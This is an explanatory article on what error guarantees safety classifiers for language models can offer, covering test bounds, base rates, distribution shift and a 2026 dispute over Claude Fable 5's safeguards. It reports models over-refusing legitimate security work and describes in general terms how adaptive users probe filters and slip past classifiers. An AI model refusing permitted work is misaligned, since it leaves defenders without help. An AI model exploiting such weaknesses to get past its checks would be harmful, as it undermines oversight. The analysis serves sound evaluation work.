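# Out-of-distribution generalisation guarantees for safety classifiers

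## What is a safety classifier, and what does an ordinary test score promise?

A safety classifier is a model that labels text, or an action an AI agent is about to take, as harmful or harmless. Companies that offer large language models run such classifiers alongside the main model, for example to block a request for help with a weapon or to cut off a reply halfway through. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) distinguishes prompt moderation, in which the classifier labels the user's request, from response moderation, in which it labels the model's answer in light of that request. Classifiers for agents label commands and tool calls.

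Before release, developers run the classifier on a test set, a collection of examples whose correct labels they know. They treat the score as evidence of how the classifier will behave once deployed. Statistical theory gives the score an exact meaning, but only under conditions that are hard to check.

### Three ways to build one

A fine-tuned text classifier starts as a general language model, which developers train further on examples of harmful and harmless text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to catch exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reads the response together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer in code words can look innocent on its own. Other classifiers of this type are much smaller. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents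 one that labels prompts and responses in a single pass and performs competitively with models 23 to 90 times its size. Some classifiers answer in words. With the template in *ExpGuard* (2026), the model answers "safe" or "unsafe", and an operator can use the probability it gives to "unsafe" as a score.

A prompted language model, or judge, is given a written policy and the text to check, and returns a verdict. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two openly downloadable models that OpenAI trained for this use. Operators can change the policy by changing the prompt, without retraining the model. However, OpenAI observed that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. OpenAI also runs smaller, faster classifiers first to choose which content its in-house judge should read.

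An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the activations of the language model it monitors. These are the lists of numbers the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) on the way to its output. The simplest probe multiplies each token's activations by learned weights and averages the results over the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes more elaborate probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes Google now runs on its Gemini models. Since the monitored model has already computed the activations, running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a judge. Operators also run a probe on all traffic and send the uncertain cases to a language model.

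### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A probe or fine-tuned classifier usually outputs a number, and the operator picks a threshold. The system flags inputs that score above the threshold and lets the rest pass. A harmful input that passes is a miss, and the share of harmful inputs missed is the miss rate, or false negative rate. A harmless input that is flagged is a false positive, and the share of harmless inputs flagged is the false positive rate. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses. No threshold eliminates both unless every harmful input scores higher than every harmless one.

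The choice of threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the classifier, used alone, flags 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data (examples kept apart from both training and testing), with a weight of 50 on flagging ordinary traffic, 5 on missing attacks and 2 on flagging harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The probe they selected missed 8.58% of the short attack prompts in the test data. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.71% of the harmless security questions. The judge in the same comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash, returned a verdict without a score, so an operator has no threshold to adjust.

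The probe and the threshold were the same, so the difference between 0.7% and 6.71% comes entirely from the inputs. An error rate describes a classifier at one threshold on one population of inputs.

Researchers often prefer a measure that needs no threshold, the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A classifier can keep a high AUC and still miss more harmful inputs at the threshold in use. Suppose every score comes out 0.2 lower in a new product. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but harmful inputs that used to score just above the threshold now fall below it and get through.

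### Domains and shifts

The theory names a population of inputs by its probability distribution. A domain is a distribution P over pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct label, a definition common to two surveys of the field, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization*, and Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*. English customer-service chats could be one domain and the commands of a coding agent another. The risk of a classifier f on P is its expected loss there:

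R(f) = E[ loss( f(x), y ) ], with (x, y) drawn from P.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the probability of an error on a random input. Nobody can observe the risk directly, because nobody has the whole distribution. A test set gives an estimate, and the usual theory assumes that its examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same fixed distribution.

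Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution that produced the training or test data and the distribution in deployment. The main kinds differ in which part of the distribution changes.

- Covariate shift: the inputs change while the correct label for each input stays the same. A filter built on English posts starts to receive Portuguese ones, and a death threat is still a death threat.
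- Label shift: the proportion of harmful inputs changes while each class looks the same inside. In the week of an election abusive messages triple in number, but they read like the abuse of the week before. (Zhou and colleagues use the phrase differently, for a change in the set of possible labels.)
- Concept shift: the correct label for the same input changes. A platform bans a slogan that it used to allow, and identical posts turn from harmless to harmful overnight.

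OpenAI encountered mild concept shift when it ran its judge models on a 2022 moderation dataset and adapted one policy to account for later changes. A judge can be adapted to such a change by editing its instructions. ROOST and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls this approach "bring-your-own-policy". A fine-tuned classifier or a probe generally needs new labels and retraining.

A developer's options for handling a shift depend on what data is available from the new domain. In domain adaptation, the developer has some data from that domain, usually without labels. For example, a firm might use logs from a trial of its chatbot in Brazil to adjust the classifier before the full launch. In domain generalisation, the developer has no data from the new domain and must use data from several existing domains to train a classifier that performs well on it. Zhou and colleagues trace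 the formal problem to work in 2011 on sorting cells in blood samples, where each patient's data followed a somewhat different distribution and collecting data from every new patient in advance was impractical. A safety classifier faces a similar problem when a new product launches, or when users invent a way of asking that nobody has recorded.

### The ordinary guarantee

The guarantee behind an ordinary test score concerns a single domain. Suppose that a developer has finished a classifier, threshold included, and then collects n labelled examples independently from the deployment distribution. Each example works like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "error" with the same unknown probability R. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the result of many such tosses can stray from its expectation. In the form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, applied to the number of errors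 among n examples, the chance that this number falls short of its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/n). Put t = nε, so that ε is the shortfall as a rate. The chance that the test understates the true error rate by ε or more is then at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ observed error rate + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

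With 3,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 2.2 percentage points. If a classifier gets 4% of the test examples wrong, its true error rate is below 6.2% with 95% confidence. The 95% describes the procedure. If many developers each drew a fresh test set and applied the formula, at most one in twenty would state a limit that was too low.

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, derives the same bound and stresses how little it assumes. It holds for every distribution and every classifier, from a linear probe to a trillion-parameter model, because the derivation uses nothing about how the classifier works. It does require the developer to choose the classifier without knowledge of the test examples. Someone who tries many versions and reports the one with the best test score has selected it partly for luck. Kramár and colleagues trained each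 of their probes from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. They note that the version with the best test score often looked much better than the one they had kept.

### The rule of three

Hoeffding's bound is loose when errors are rare, which is the case that matters for safety. A sharper calculation is available for a classifier that catches every harmful example in its test. Let p be its true miss rate. The chance of no misses in n independent harmful examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. A value of p is hard to reconcile with a clean test if it makes that chance smaller than 5%, so the 95% upper limit is the p that solves

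(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* uses this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. Because (1 − p)ⁿ is at most exp(−np), the limit is at most ln(20)/n, or about 2.996/n. This gives the rule of three. If a classifier misses none of n harmful examples, its miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications.

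For n = 3,000 and no misses, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that miss rate, a classifier would still catch all 3,000 harmful inputs about 5% of the time. Hoeffding's bound for the same result is 2.2%. A single miss raises the exact limit to about 0.16%, and three misses raise it to about 0.26%.

Selection weakens the guarantee here too. If a developer tests 100 candidate classifiers on the same 3,000 examples and keeps one that missed nothing, a safe calculation divides the 5% chance of error among the candidates. The upper limit on the miss rate then rises from 3/n (0.1%) to 7.6/n (0.25%).

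Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to harmful outputs of language models. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a harmful output, so a common benchmark of 520 prompts is large enough. The same benchmark provides little evidence about rarer failures. Finding no harmful outputs on all 520 prompts multiplies the odds of a 0.1% rate against a 0.05% rate by only 0.77, which is weak evidence for the lower rate. With 3,000 such trials, the factor would be 0.22.

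All of these figures assume independent examples. If someone produces 3,000 attack prompts from 30 templates, and the classifier catches either all or none of the prompts from each template, the effective sample size is closer to 30 and the limit is closer to 10%.

### Why overall error misleads

The overall error rate mixes misses and false positives in proportion to how common harm is. If a share q of inputs is harmful, then

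overall error = q × miss rate + (1 − q) × false positive rate.

When q is tiny, misses contribute almost nothing to the sum. If a service receives 10 million inputs a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier that flags nothing misses 1,000 harmful inputs a day, while one that catches 95% of them misses 50.

| Classifier | Miss rate | False positive rate | Harmful inputs missed per day | Harmless inputs flagged per day | Overall error |
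|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 100% | 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 0.01% |
| Catches most harm | 5% | 0.1% | 50 | 9,999 | 0.10% |

The useless classifier has one tenth the overall error of the other. Even a tight bound on overall error could therefore hold for a system that lets every harmful input through.

The miss rate alone is no better as a target, since a classifier that flags everything has a miss rate of zero. Even the good classifier in the table raises about ten false alarms for each correct flag. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a widely used guard model from Meta, on predicting from the prompts alone which exchanges were unsafe. It caught 73% of the unsafe exchanges, but only about 5% of its flags were correct.

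A useful guarantee therefore needs two limits, one on the miss rate from a sample of n harmful inputs and one on the false positive rate from a separate sample of harmless inputs, with its own n. Certifying a false positive rate below 0.05% takes at least 6,000 harmless examples with no flags. If each limit holds with 95% confidence, both hold together with at least 90%. Separate limits also remain valid under pure label shift, because neither depends on how common harm is, whereas overall error and the share of flags that are correct both change with it.

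The harmful sample is harder to collect. If 1 input in 10,000 is harmful, a random draw of 3,000 inputs from live traffic has about a 74% chance of containing no harmful inputs, and finding 3,000 harmful ones would mean labelling around 30 million. So developers use substitutes. In the Gemini study, security experts curated the short attack prompts, and the longer attack conversations were synthetic.

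When test inputs are substitutes for deployment inputs, the guarantee covers the distribution that produced the substitutes. Kaur therefore lists agreement between test inputs and deployment as a requirement separate from sample size, and Langford calls independent sampling from the distribution in question the "only unverifiable assumption" in his theory. A larger sample size n shrinks the 3/n margin around the miss rate on the test distribution, but it doesn't reduce any gap between that rate and the miss rate in deployment. If a classifier catches all 3,000 expert-curated attack prompts in a test, we can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 prompts of that kind. The same bound applies in deployment if the harmful inputs there come from the same distribution.

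## Where does deployment break the assumption behind the test score?

The bound on a classifier's error assumes that the test inputs come from the deployment distribution, that each is an independent draw, that the labels match the operator's current policy, and that the classifier in service is the one that was tested. All four assumptions can fail for deployed safety classifiers. Some failures are mild. For example, harmful traffic can rise without changing the miss rate or the false positive rate. But when a user studies the filter and rewrites a request until it passes, neither measured rate is a good guide to how often the classifier will err.

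### When harm is rare

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs and finds a miss rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 100 inputs of each kind, it flags 90 harmful ones and 1 harmless one, so about 99% of its flags are correct.

In deployment, 1 input in 10,000 is harmful. A million inputs then contain 100 harmful ones, of which the classifier catches 90, and 999,900 harmless ones, of which it flags 9,999. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags are correct, or about 0.9%. In general, for a share q of harmful inputs, a miss rate m and a false positive rate f,

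share of flags that are correct = q(1 − m) / [ q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f ].

Both error rates, and any limits on them, stay the same under this label shift, but a reviewer now reads 111 false alarms for each real case. For half the flags to be correct at this base rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. By the rule of three, certifying that rate would require testing about 33,000 harmless examples with no flags.

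### Ten thousand prompts from twenty templates

Even a moderate correlation between results on prompts from the same template reduces the effective sample size.

Score each prompt 1 if the classifier misses it and 0 if it catches it. Let σ² be the variance of a score and ρ the correlation between two scores from the same template. The variance of the average over m prompts from one template is

(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

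The mean score over m independent prompts has variance σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of a single prompt's score. If the prompts share a template and their scores have pairwise correlation ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 20 templates of 500 prompts each and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.3 = 150.7, so the 10,000 prompts estimate the mean score about as precisely as 66 independent prompts would.

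If the measured miss rate is 10%, its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, compared with 0.3 if the prompts are treated as independent. If the classifier missed nothing, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the miss rate at 0.03% for 10,000 independent prompts and about 4.5% for an effective size of 66. The second figure is approximate because the design effect corrects only the variance, not the whole distribution. More prompts from the same templates barely help, because the effective size can never exceed 20/0.3, or about 67. Spreading the same 10,000 prompts over 2,000 templates would raise the effective size to about 4,500.

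Dependence between test examples widens the margin of error around the measured rate but does not bias the rate. Even the wider margin applies only to the kinds of attack that the templates represent.

### Artificial data

A guarantee for a classifier trained entirely on synthetic conversations can still be valid if the developer tests the classifier on real ones. If the developer instead splits one synthetic dataset into training and test sets, the guarantee covers only synthetic conversations.

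Single-class datasets make this worse. Many datasets contain only attacks or only ordinary chats, so a developer who needs both pools them, and the source of a text then predicts its label. Suppose a language model wrote all the harmful examples and real users wrote all the harmless ones. A classifier could learn to recognise the language model's style, a shortcut that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. It would make no errors on the held-out part of the pooled data, and both error limits would be correct for that data. But the limits would not apply to a service where people write all the inputs. There, the classifier would flag nothing and miss every harmful request.

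### New lengths, languages and interfaces

A classifier tested on short English messages may later have to read a long contract, a question in Yoruba, or a web page that an agent has just opened. These are covariate shifts, because the inputs change while the rule for labelling them can stay the same. The test distribution then no longer represents the one in use.

A difference in input length between testing and deployment can be enough to break the assumption. Suppose a probe averages its scores over all tokens, and a harmful 200-token passage scores 1 on each token while the surrounding text scores 0. The average is 0.5 in a 400-token message but 0.01 in a 20,000-token document, well below any threshold that suited the short message.

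An operator can still bound the overall miss rate if they know what share of harmful inputs is of a kind the test didn't cover. Suppose the test shows a miss rate of at most 0.1% on the kinds it covered, and 10% of harmful inputs in deployment are of other kinds. In the worst case the classifier misses all of those, and the overall miss rate is just over 10%.

Dialect can also bias the labels. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets correlated with markers of African American English. Classifiers trained on those ratings were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect, or by self-identified African Americans, as offensive. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers made them aware of its dialect. Xuhui Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges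 in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, found that relabelling the data reduced bias more than existing debiasing methods did. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues reported that annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic.

These studies tested older classifiers, but the problem for the guarantee doesn't depend on the model. If the same kind of annotator labels both the training and test sets, and mislabels some harmless tweets as harmful, the test counts the classifier's flags on those tweets as correct. The i.i.d. assumption can still hold perfectly, but the bound then limits only how often the classifier disagrees with those annotators.

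### Defenders who write like attackers

This problem also arises in computer security, where the text of a request alone may not determine its label. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study, analysed 2,390 requests to language models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, although all of them had a legitimate purpose.

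The models refused 30.5% of requests containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload", 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. The refusal rate reached 43.8% for system hardening (closing weak points before an attack) and was zero for log analysis. The models also refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of those without such a statement. This may be because claims of permission are also common in attempts to trick a model.

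Attack-like terms explain fewer of the refusals than the ratio suggests. The three percentages imply that about 5% of the requests contained such a term, so nearly nine in ten refusals were of requests without one. Keywords and statements of permission together predicted refusals poorly, with an AUC of 0.572. A numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning predicted them better, with an AUC of 0.827, so the models seem to have refused requests because they broadly resembled harmful ones.

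The study measured refusals by three models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and did not test a separate safety classifier. It counted vague or deflecting answers as refusals and detected them by matching phrases. Still, a separate classifier that reads only the text faces the same overlap, because a defender and an intruder can use identical words to ask how a piece of malware survives a reboot. If a product gains many security customers, that question becomes more likely to be innocent, which is a concept shift even though no one has edited the policy.

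An average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose that defenders who protect hospitals and power grids send 1% of a service's harmless requests, and a classifier flags 12.2% of theirs and 0.1% of everyone else's. An operator could accurately certify an overall false positive rate of 0.22% while blocking about one in eight of the defenders' harmless requests.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

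The same conflict arose in June 2026 around a separate classifier in wide use. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When one flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said in its launch post that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

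Security professionals complained within days. According to Сизов (2026), in *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*, a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch report, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force said that Fable balked even at reading a blog post, and security veteran Matt Suiche told TechCrunch that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the switch. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

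Many of these blocks were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway, to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In a later post, Anthropic listed secure coding, debugging, log analysis and incident response as benign uses that the classifiers are not meant to block. It put scans of publicly accessible systems in a low-risk category, but still blocked a large fraction of that category. By this classification, the block on Suiche's secure code was a false positive, while a block on a scan was intended. A user who counts both as errors will measure a higher false positive rate than Anthropic does on the same traffic.

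The 5% average also can't stand in for the rate among people who analyse malware for a living. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, an academic benchmark with a different population of inputs. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 5%, since it is a share of single questions rather than sessions, and it can't stand in for the malware analysts' rate either.

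The other half of the dispute concerned misses. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way past its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for all users because it could not check nationalities in real time. Anthropic argued that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, and that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, who read the research, took a similar view. According to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, she described the behaviour as the "find, fix, and test" loop that defenders run every day. The parties therefore disagreed about whether the episode was a serious miss, and a test score can't settle that because it is calculated on the assumption that the labels are correct.

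Anthropic then trained a new cyber classifier, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The company said that the new version blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only one technique, so it is close to a test on a single template. A guarantee applies to one fixed classifier, so an error limit from before launch did not carry over to the replacement. The rates changed again on 1 September with the release of Fable 5.1. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

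### Policies, time and new models

When a policy changes, a test set labelled under the old policy no longer measures how well a classifier applies the current one. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked and narrowed the rule two months later. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff rewrote the rules to exempt harmless uses, developed new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, switches to the weaker model on biology requests fell by about 85%. Blocking a question about a lab result counted as correct in June but as a false positive in August. An operator who kept the June labels would have scored the retrained classifier below the old one, even though it fit the new policy better.

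Labels can also become wrong while the policy's wording stays the same. The July list of cyber uses forbids Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities "that are not easily found by other widely available models", so whether an answer breaks the rule depends on what competing models can do at the time. When a rival releases a stronger model, some answers that were harmful under the rule become harmless, and their labels in the test set stay wrong until someone changes them.

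The inputs also drift as users pick up new slang and news events bring new subjects. Upgrading the main model changes the text that a response classifier reads, since the new model may write longer answers or solve problems that the old one got wrong. An activation probe depends even more closely on the main model, because its weights are fitted to that model's activations, and the same positions can mean something else in a successor. The old error limit applies to the probe on the old model, so it doesn't cover the probe on the new one.

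### Labels only for flagged inputs

An operator could notice many of these changes by labelling live traffic, but reviewers mostly see what the classifier has flagged, which hides the miss rate.

In the earlier example, a million inputs include 100 harmful ones, and the classifier catches 90 of them. If attackers change their wording and the miss rate rises from 10% to 90%, reviewers will find only 10 harmful inputs among the flags. They would also find about 10 if the classifier worked as before and only 11 harmful inputs had arrived, so they can't tell from the flagged inputs alone whether the classifier has failed or fewer harmful inputs have arrived.

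Dividing the number of false flags by the number of inputs still gives a close estimate of the false positive rate, because nearly all traffic is harmless. But the data needed to calculate an upper limit on the miss rate is no longer available. Random checks of unflagged inputs seldom provide it, because with the original classifier, a sample of 3,000 unflagged inputs has about a 3% chance of containing a harmful one.

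Complaints have the same bias, because people report wrongful blocks but attackers don't report their successes. Retraining on reviewed flags can then make the classifier block fewer harmless inputs while teaching it nothing about the harmful ones it let through. Anthropic could check more widely, because it retains all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days. Its launch post lists detecting new attacks and reducing false positives as reasons.

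### Users who respond to the filter

In all the failures so far, inputs still come from a distribution that someone could in principle sample. This is no longer true when users react to the classifier, because what they send next depends on what it blocked before. Their inputs are not independent, and the distribution changes as soon as a blocked user tries something else. People who adapt to a filter often defeat defences that passed fixed tests.

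An attacker can sometimes get past a classifier by repetition alone. At a miss rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance that at least one gets through. Feedback improves those odds, because every notice that a request has gone to the weaker model shows an attacker which side of the threshold it fell on. Anthropic explained why it had at first hidden another Fable 5 safeguard, one against use of the model for AI development: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

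Anthropic used both fixed and adaptive tests before the launch. An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with or without 30 publicly known techniques for evading safeguards. Because that test has a sample size, it could support a bound for requests of that kind. The company also paid outsiders for successful attacks, and in over 1,000 hours nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Hours of effort by people who learn as they go are stronger evidence about determined attackers than a fixed list of prompts, but they aren't independent samples, so the rule of three can't turn them into a bound.

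Harmless users also adapt, and some leave. When Campbell and colleagues removed the statements of permission from the students' requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so an honest defender has a reason to explain less. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If the users a classifier blocks most often leave, its measured false positive rate falls even though the classifier hasn't improved.

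## Can anything be guaranteed about a setting that was never sampled?

Training and test data alone can't guarantee a limit on a classifier's error in a setting that was never sampled, whatever the method and however many examples there are. The developer also has to assume something about how the new setting relates to the sampled ones. The available guarantees differ mainly in what they assume and in whether anyone could check those assumptions.

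### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose a developer trains a filter on general chat traffic that contains no questions about malware, then plans a product that will attract many of them. In world A, the customers are hospital security teams, and every malware question is harmless. In world B, criminals buy access through resellers and ask the same questions in the same words, all of them harmful.

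The old traffic is identical in both worlds, so the developer trains the same classifier, runs the same test and gets the same score. On a malware question, any verdict is right in one world and wrong in the other. Across all the malware questions, therefore,

error in world A + error in world B = 1.

If the classifier flags 30% of the malware questions, it has a false positive rate of 30% in world A and a miss rate of 70% in world B. These two rates always add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Tossing a coin gives an error rate of 50% in both worlds, and no method has a better worst case. If malware questions make up a share r of the new product's traffic, the overall error rate is at least r/2 in one of the worlds.

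Collecting more of the old traffic does not help, because the extra examples are also the same in both worlds. If the classifier is built from a large language model, the model's pretraining text does not help either, for the same reason.

The two worlds need not be equally plausible, and a developer can reasonably dismiss one in which death threats in Portuguese are harmless. But this assumes something about labels that nobody has collected, and a guarantee that depends on the assumption is no more reliable than the assumption itself. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) make the same point in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* about methods that have estimated accuracy well in past experiments. Anyone who uses such a method on a new shift implicitly assumes that whatever made it work before still holds.

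### Why unlabelled data is not enough

A developer often has some data from the new setting but no labels for it. Unlabelled malware questions would be useless in the example above, since both worlds produce the same ones. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that the problem remains under conditions that look much more favourable. In their setting, a learning method receives labelled examples from a source domain and unlabelled examples from a target domain. They studied three assumptions:

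- Covariate shift: the correct label for each input is the same in both domains.
- Similar inputs: classifiers of the kind in use can hardly tell the inputs of one domain from those of the other.
- A good joint classifier: some single classifier of that kind has a low error on both domains.

Assuming covariate shift and either similar inputs or a good joint classifier does not guarantee success. For each pair of assumptions, impossibility theorems give a source and a target domain on which every learning method can fail. For any method and any sample size, some labelling of the target satisfies both assumptions but gives the method an error of at least 50%, with probability at least one half.

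In the construction with similar inputs, all inputs lie on a line, and each classifier flags everything on one side of a cut. The source inputs are the odd-numbered points, all harmless, and the target inputs are the even-numbered points between them. Every stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of each domain, so these classifiers can't separate the two domains. But no point belongs to both domains, so the covariate shift assumption doesn't constrain the labels of the even points. Those points could all be harmless or all be harmful without any change in the data.

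Text resembles this example, because two users rarely type the same long message. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that when inputs seldom repeat, almost any pattern of labels is consistent with covariate shift. An operator who is certain that a new product changes only the inputs, and not the labelling rule, may therefore still have no guarantee.

Reweighting, a common remedy, gives extra weight to training examples that resemble the target inputs. The paper shows that it can help or do harm, and that no one can tell which from unlabelled data. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all are harmful except those between 0.97 and 0.99. A classifier flags everything below a cutoff. Ordinary training sets the cutoff at 0.97, which misclassifies 1% of source inputs, because a cutoff of 1 would misclassify 2%. Suppose also that all the target inputs lie above 0.99.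 The few source inputs in that range are harmful, so reweighting moves the cutoff to 1. If the target inputs are harmful too, ordinary training misses all of them and reweighting catches them all. If the correct label there has changed to harmless, ordinary training makes no errors and reweighting wrongly flags every target input.

Stronger assumptions can make learning possible, but it may still take an impractical amount of data. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that even under very strong assumptions, the total sample required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, though in some settings most of the sample can be unlabelled. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token messages.

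These theorems all concern the worst case, and adaptation often works in practice. Error in the new setting can be bounded without assuming covariate shift if its inputs are similar to the training inputs and some single classifier does well in both settings.

### A bound with two unknown terms

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, state this guarantee as a bound. Let H be the class of classifiers from which the developer chooses, for example all linear probes on one model's activations. For every classifier h in H,

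target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d + λ.

The source error is the risk of h on the source domain, which an ordinary test can estimate.

The term d is the HΔH-divergence between the two domains. To find it, take two classifiers in H and compare how often they disagree with each other on source inputs and on target inputs. Then look for the pair whose two disagreement rates differ most. The divergence is twice that difference, so it lies between 0 and 2. (HΔH stands for the sets of inputs on which two members of H disagree.)

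The term λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. If λ is large, no classifier in H has low error on both domains.

The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves λ. If h is wrong about an input, then either h* is wrong about it too or the two classifiers disagree. This is the triangle inequality for classification errors, and the proof uses it twice:

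1. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target.
2. By the definition of d, their disagreement rate on the target is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus ½ d.
3. Two classifiers can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on the source is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

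Adding these up leaves the source error of h, ½ d and the two errors of h*, which sum to λ.

If the source error is 2%, the divergence is 0.3 and λ is 1%, the bound on the target error is 2% + 15% + 1% = 18%. This follows because, if h* is wrong on 0.5% of each domain, h and h* disagree on at most 2.5% of source inputs. They therefore disagree on at most 17.5% of target inputs, and h is wrong on at most 18% of the target. Researchers still use bounds of this form. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) proves one that covers a wider family of losses and limits how far the error can move in either direction.

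Nobody can measure d or λ for a domain that has never been sampled. Estimating d requires unlabelled inputs from both domains. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues estimate a divergence of this kind by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, where a lower error means a larger divergence. Estimating λ requires labels from the target, and a developer who had those could test the safety classifier on them directly. Without target data, a cautious developer has to allow for a divergence of 2, and the bound then exceeds 100%.

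Unlabelled target data rarely makes the bound useful either. When m unlabelled inputs from each domain are available, the theorem adds a sampling margin of

4 √( (2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ),

where v, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class H is. For linear probes on 4,096 activations, v is 4,097. With a million inputs from each domain and 95% confidence, the margin is 138 percentage points. Bringing it down to 1 point would take about 33 billion inputs from each.

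The divergence d is often close to its maximum of 2. A linear probe can probably tell English from Yoruba almost perfectly, which makes d nearly 2 even if the filter works equally well in both languages. Rosenfeld and Garg describe such bounds as usually vacuous in real settings, partly because they have to cover every classifier in H when an operator cares about only one. Training the model to produce similar features in both domains lowers d, but Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) showed with a constructed example that this doesn't guarantee a low target error, even when the source error is also low.

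### What the 18% leaves out

The bound covers overall error, and missed harmful inputs add little to that error when harmful inputs are rare. If 1 input in 10,000 is harmful, any bound of 0.01% or more, including one of 18%, allows a classifier to miss every harmful input.

One way around this is to apply the theorem to harmful inputs alone. The source then consists of the harmful inputs in the training distribution and the target of the harmful inputs in deployment, so the error on each is a miss rate. The term λ drops out as long as H contains the classifier that flags everything, because that classifier misses nothing in either domain. What remains is

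target miss rate ≤ source miss rate + ½ d,

where d is now the divergence between the two harmful populations. With a source miss rate of 2% and a divergence of 0.3, the limit is 17%. An operator could use a limit like that, but estimating d now takes a sample of harmful inputs from deployment. Once someone has found and labelled that sample, it can measure the miss rate directly.

### Assuming that the new setting is close

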